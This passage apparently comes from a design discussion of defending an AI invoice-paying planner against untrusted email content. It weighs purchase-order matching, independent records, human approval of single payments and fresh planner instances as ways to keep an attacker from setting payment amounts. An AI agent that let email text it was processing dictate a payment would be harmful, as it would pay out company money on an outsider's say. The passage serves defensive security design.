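Sanitisation therefore doesn't have to be the only way back to trust, but the alternatives don't remove the need to check the amount. A fresh process avoids the check by leaving the invoice unpaid. The matching sanitiser, derivation and corroboration all rely on finding the amount in data the company already trusts. If the purchase order is labelled T and lists €400, the planner could read the amount there without opening the email, and the invoice would serve only as a reminder to pay.

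For routine invoices, matching the purchase order is the best choice, because it is automatic and an outsider can't choose the amount. A second, independent record is worth requiring for large payments. When no order exists, an employee should approve the single payment, with the amount, the supplier's name and the account number from the register shown on the screen. That approval leaves the planner at U, so a careless answer costs the company only that payment. The company can then start a fresh planner for the next invoice, so that nothing in this morning's email affects it.
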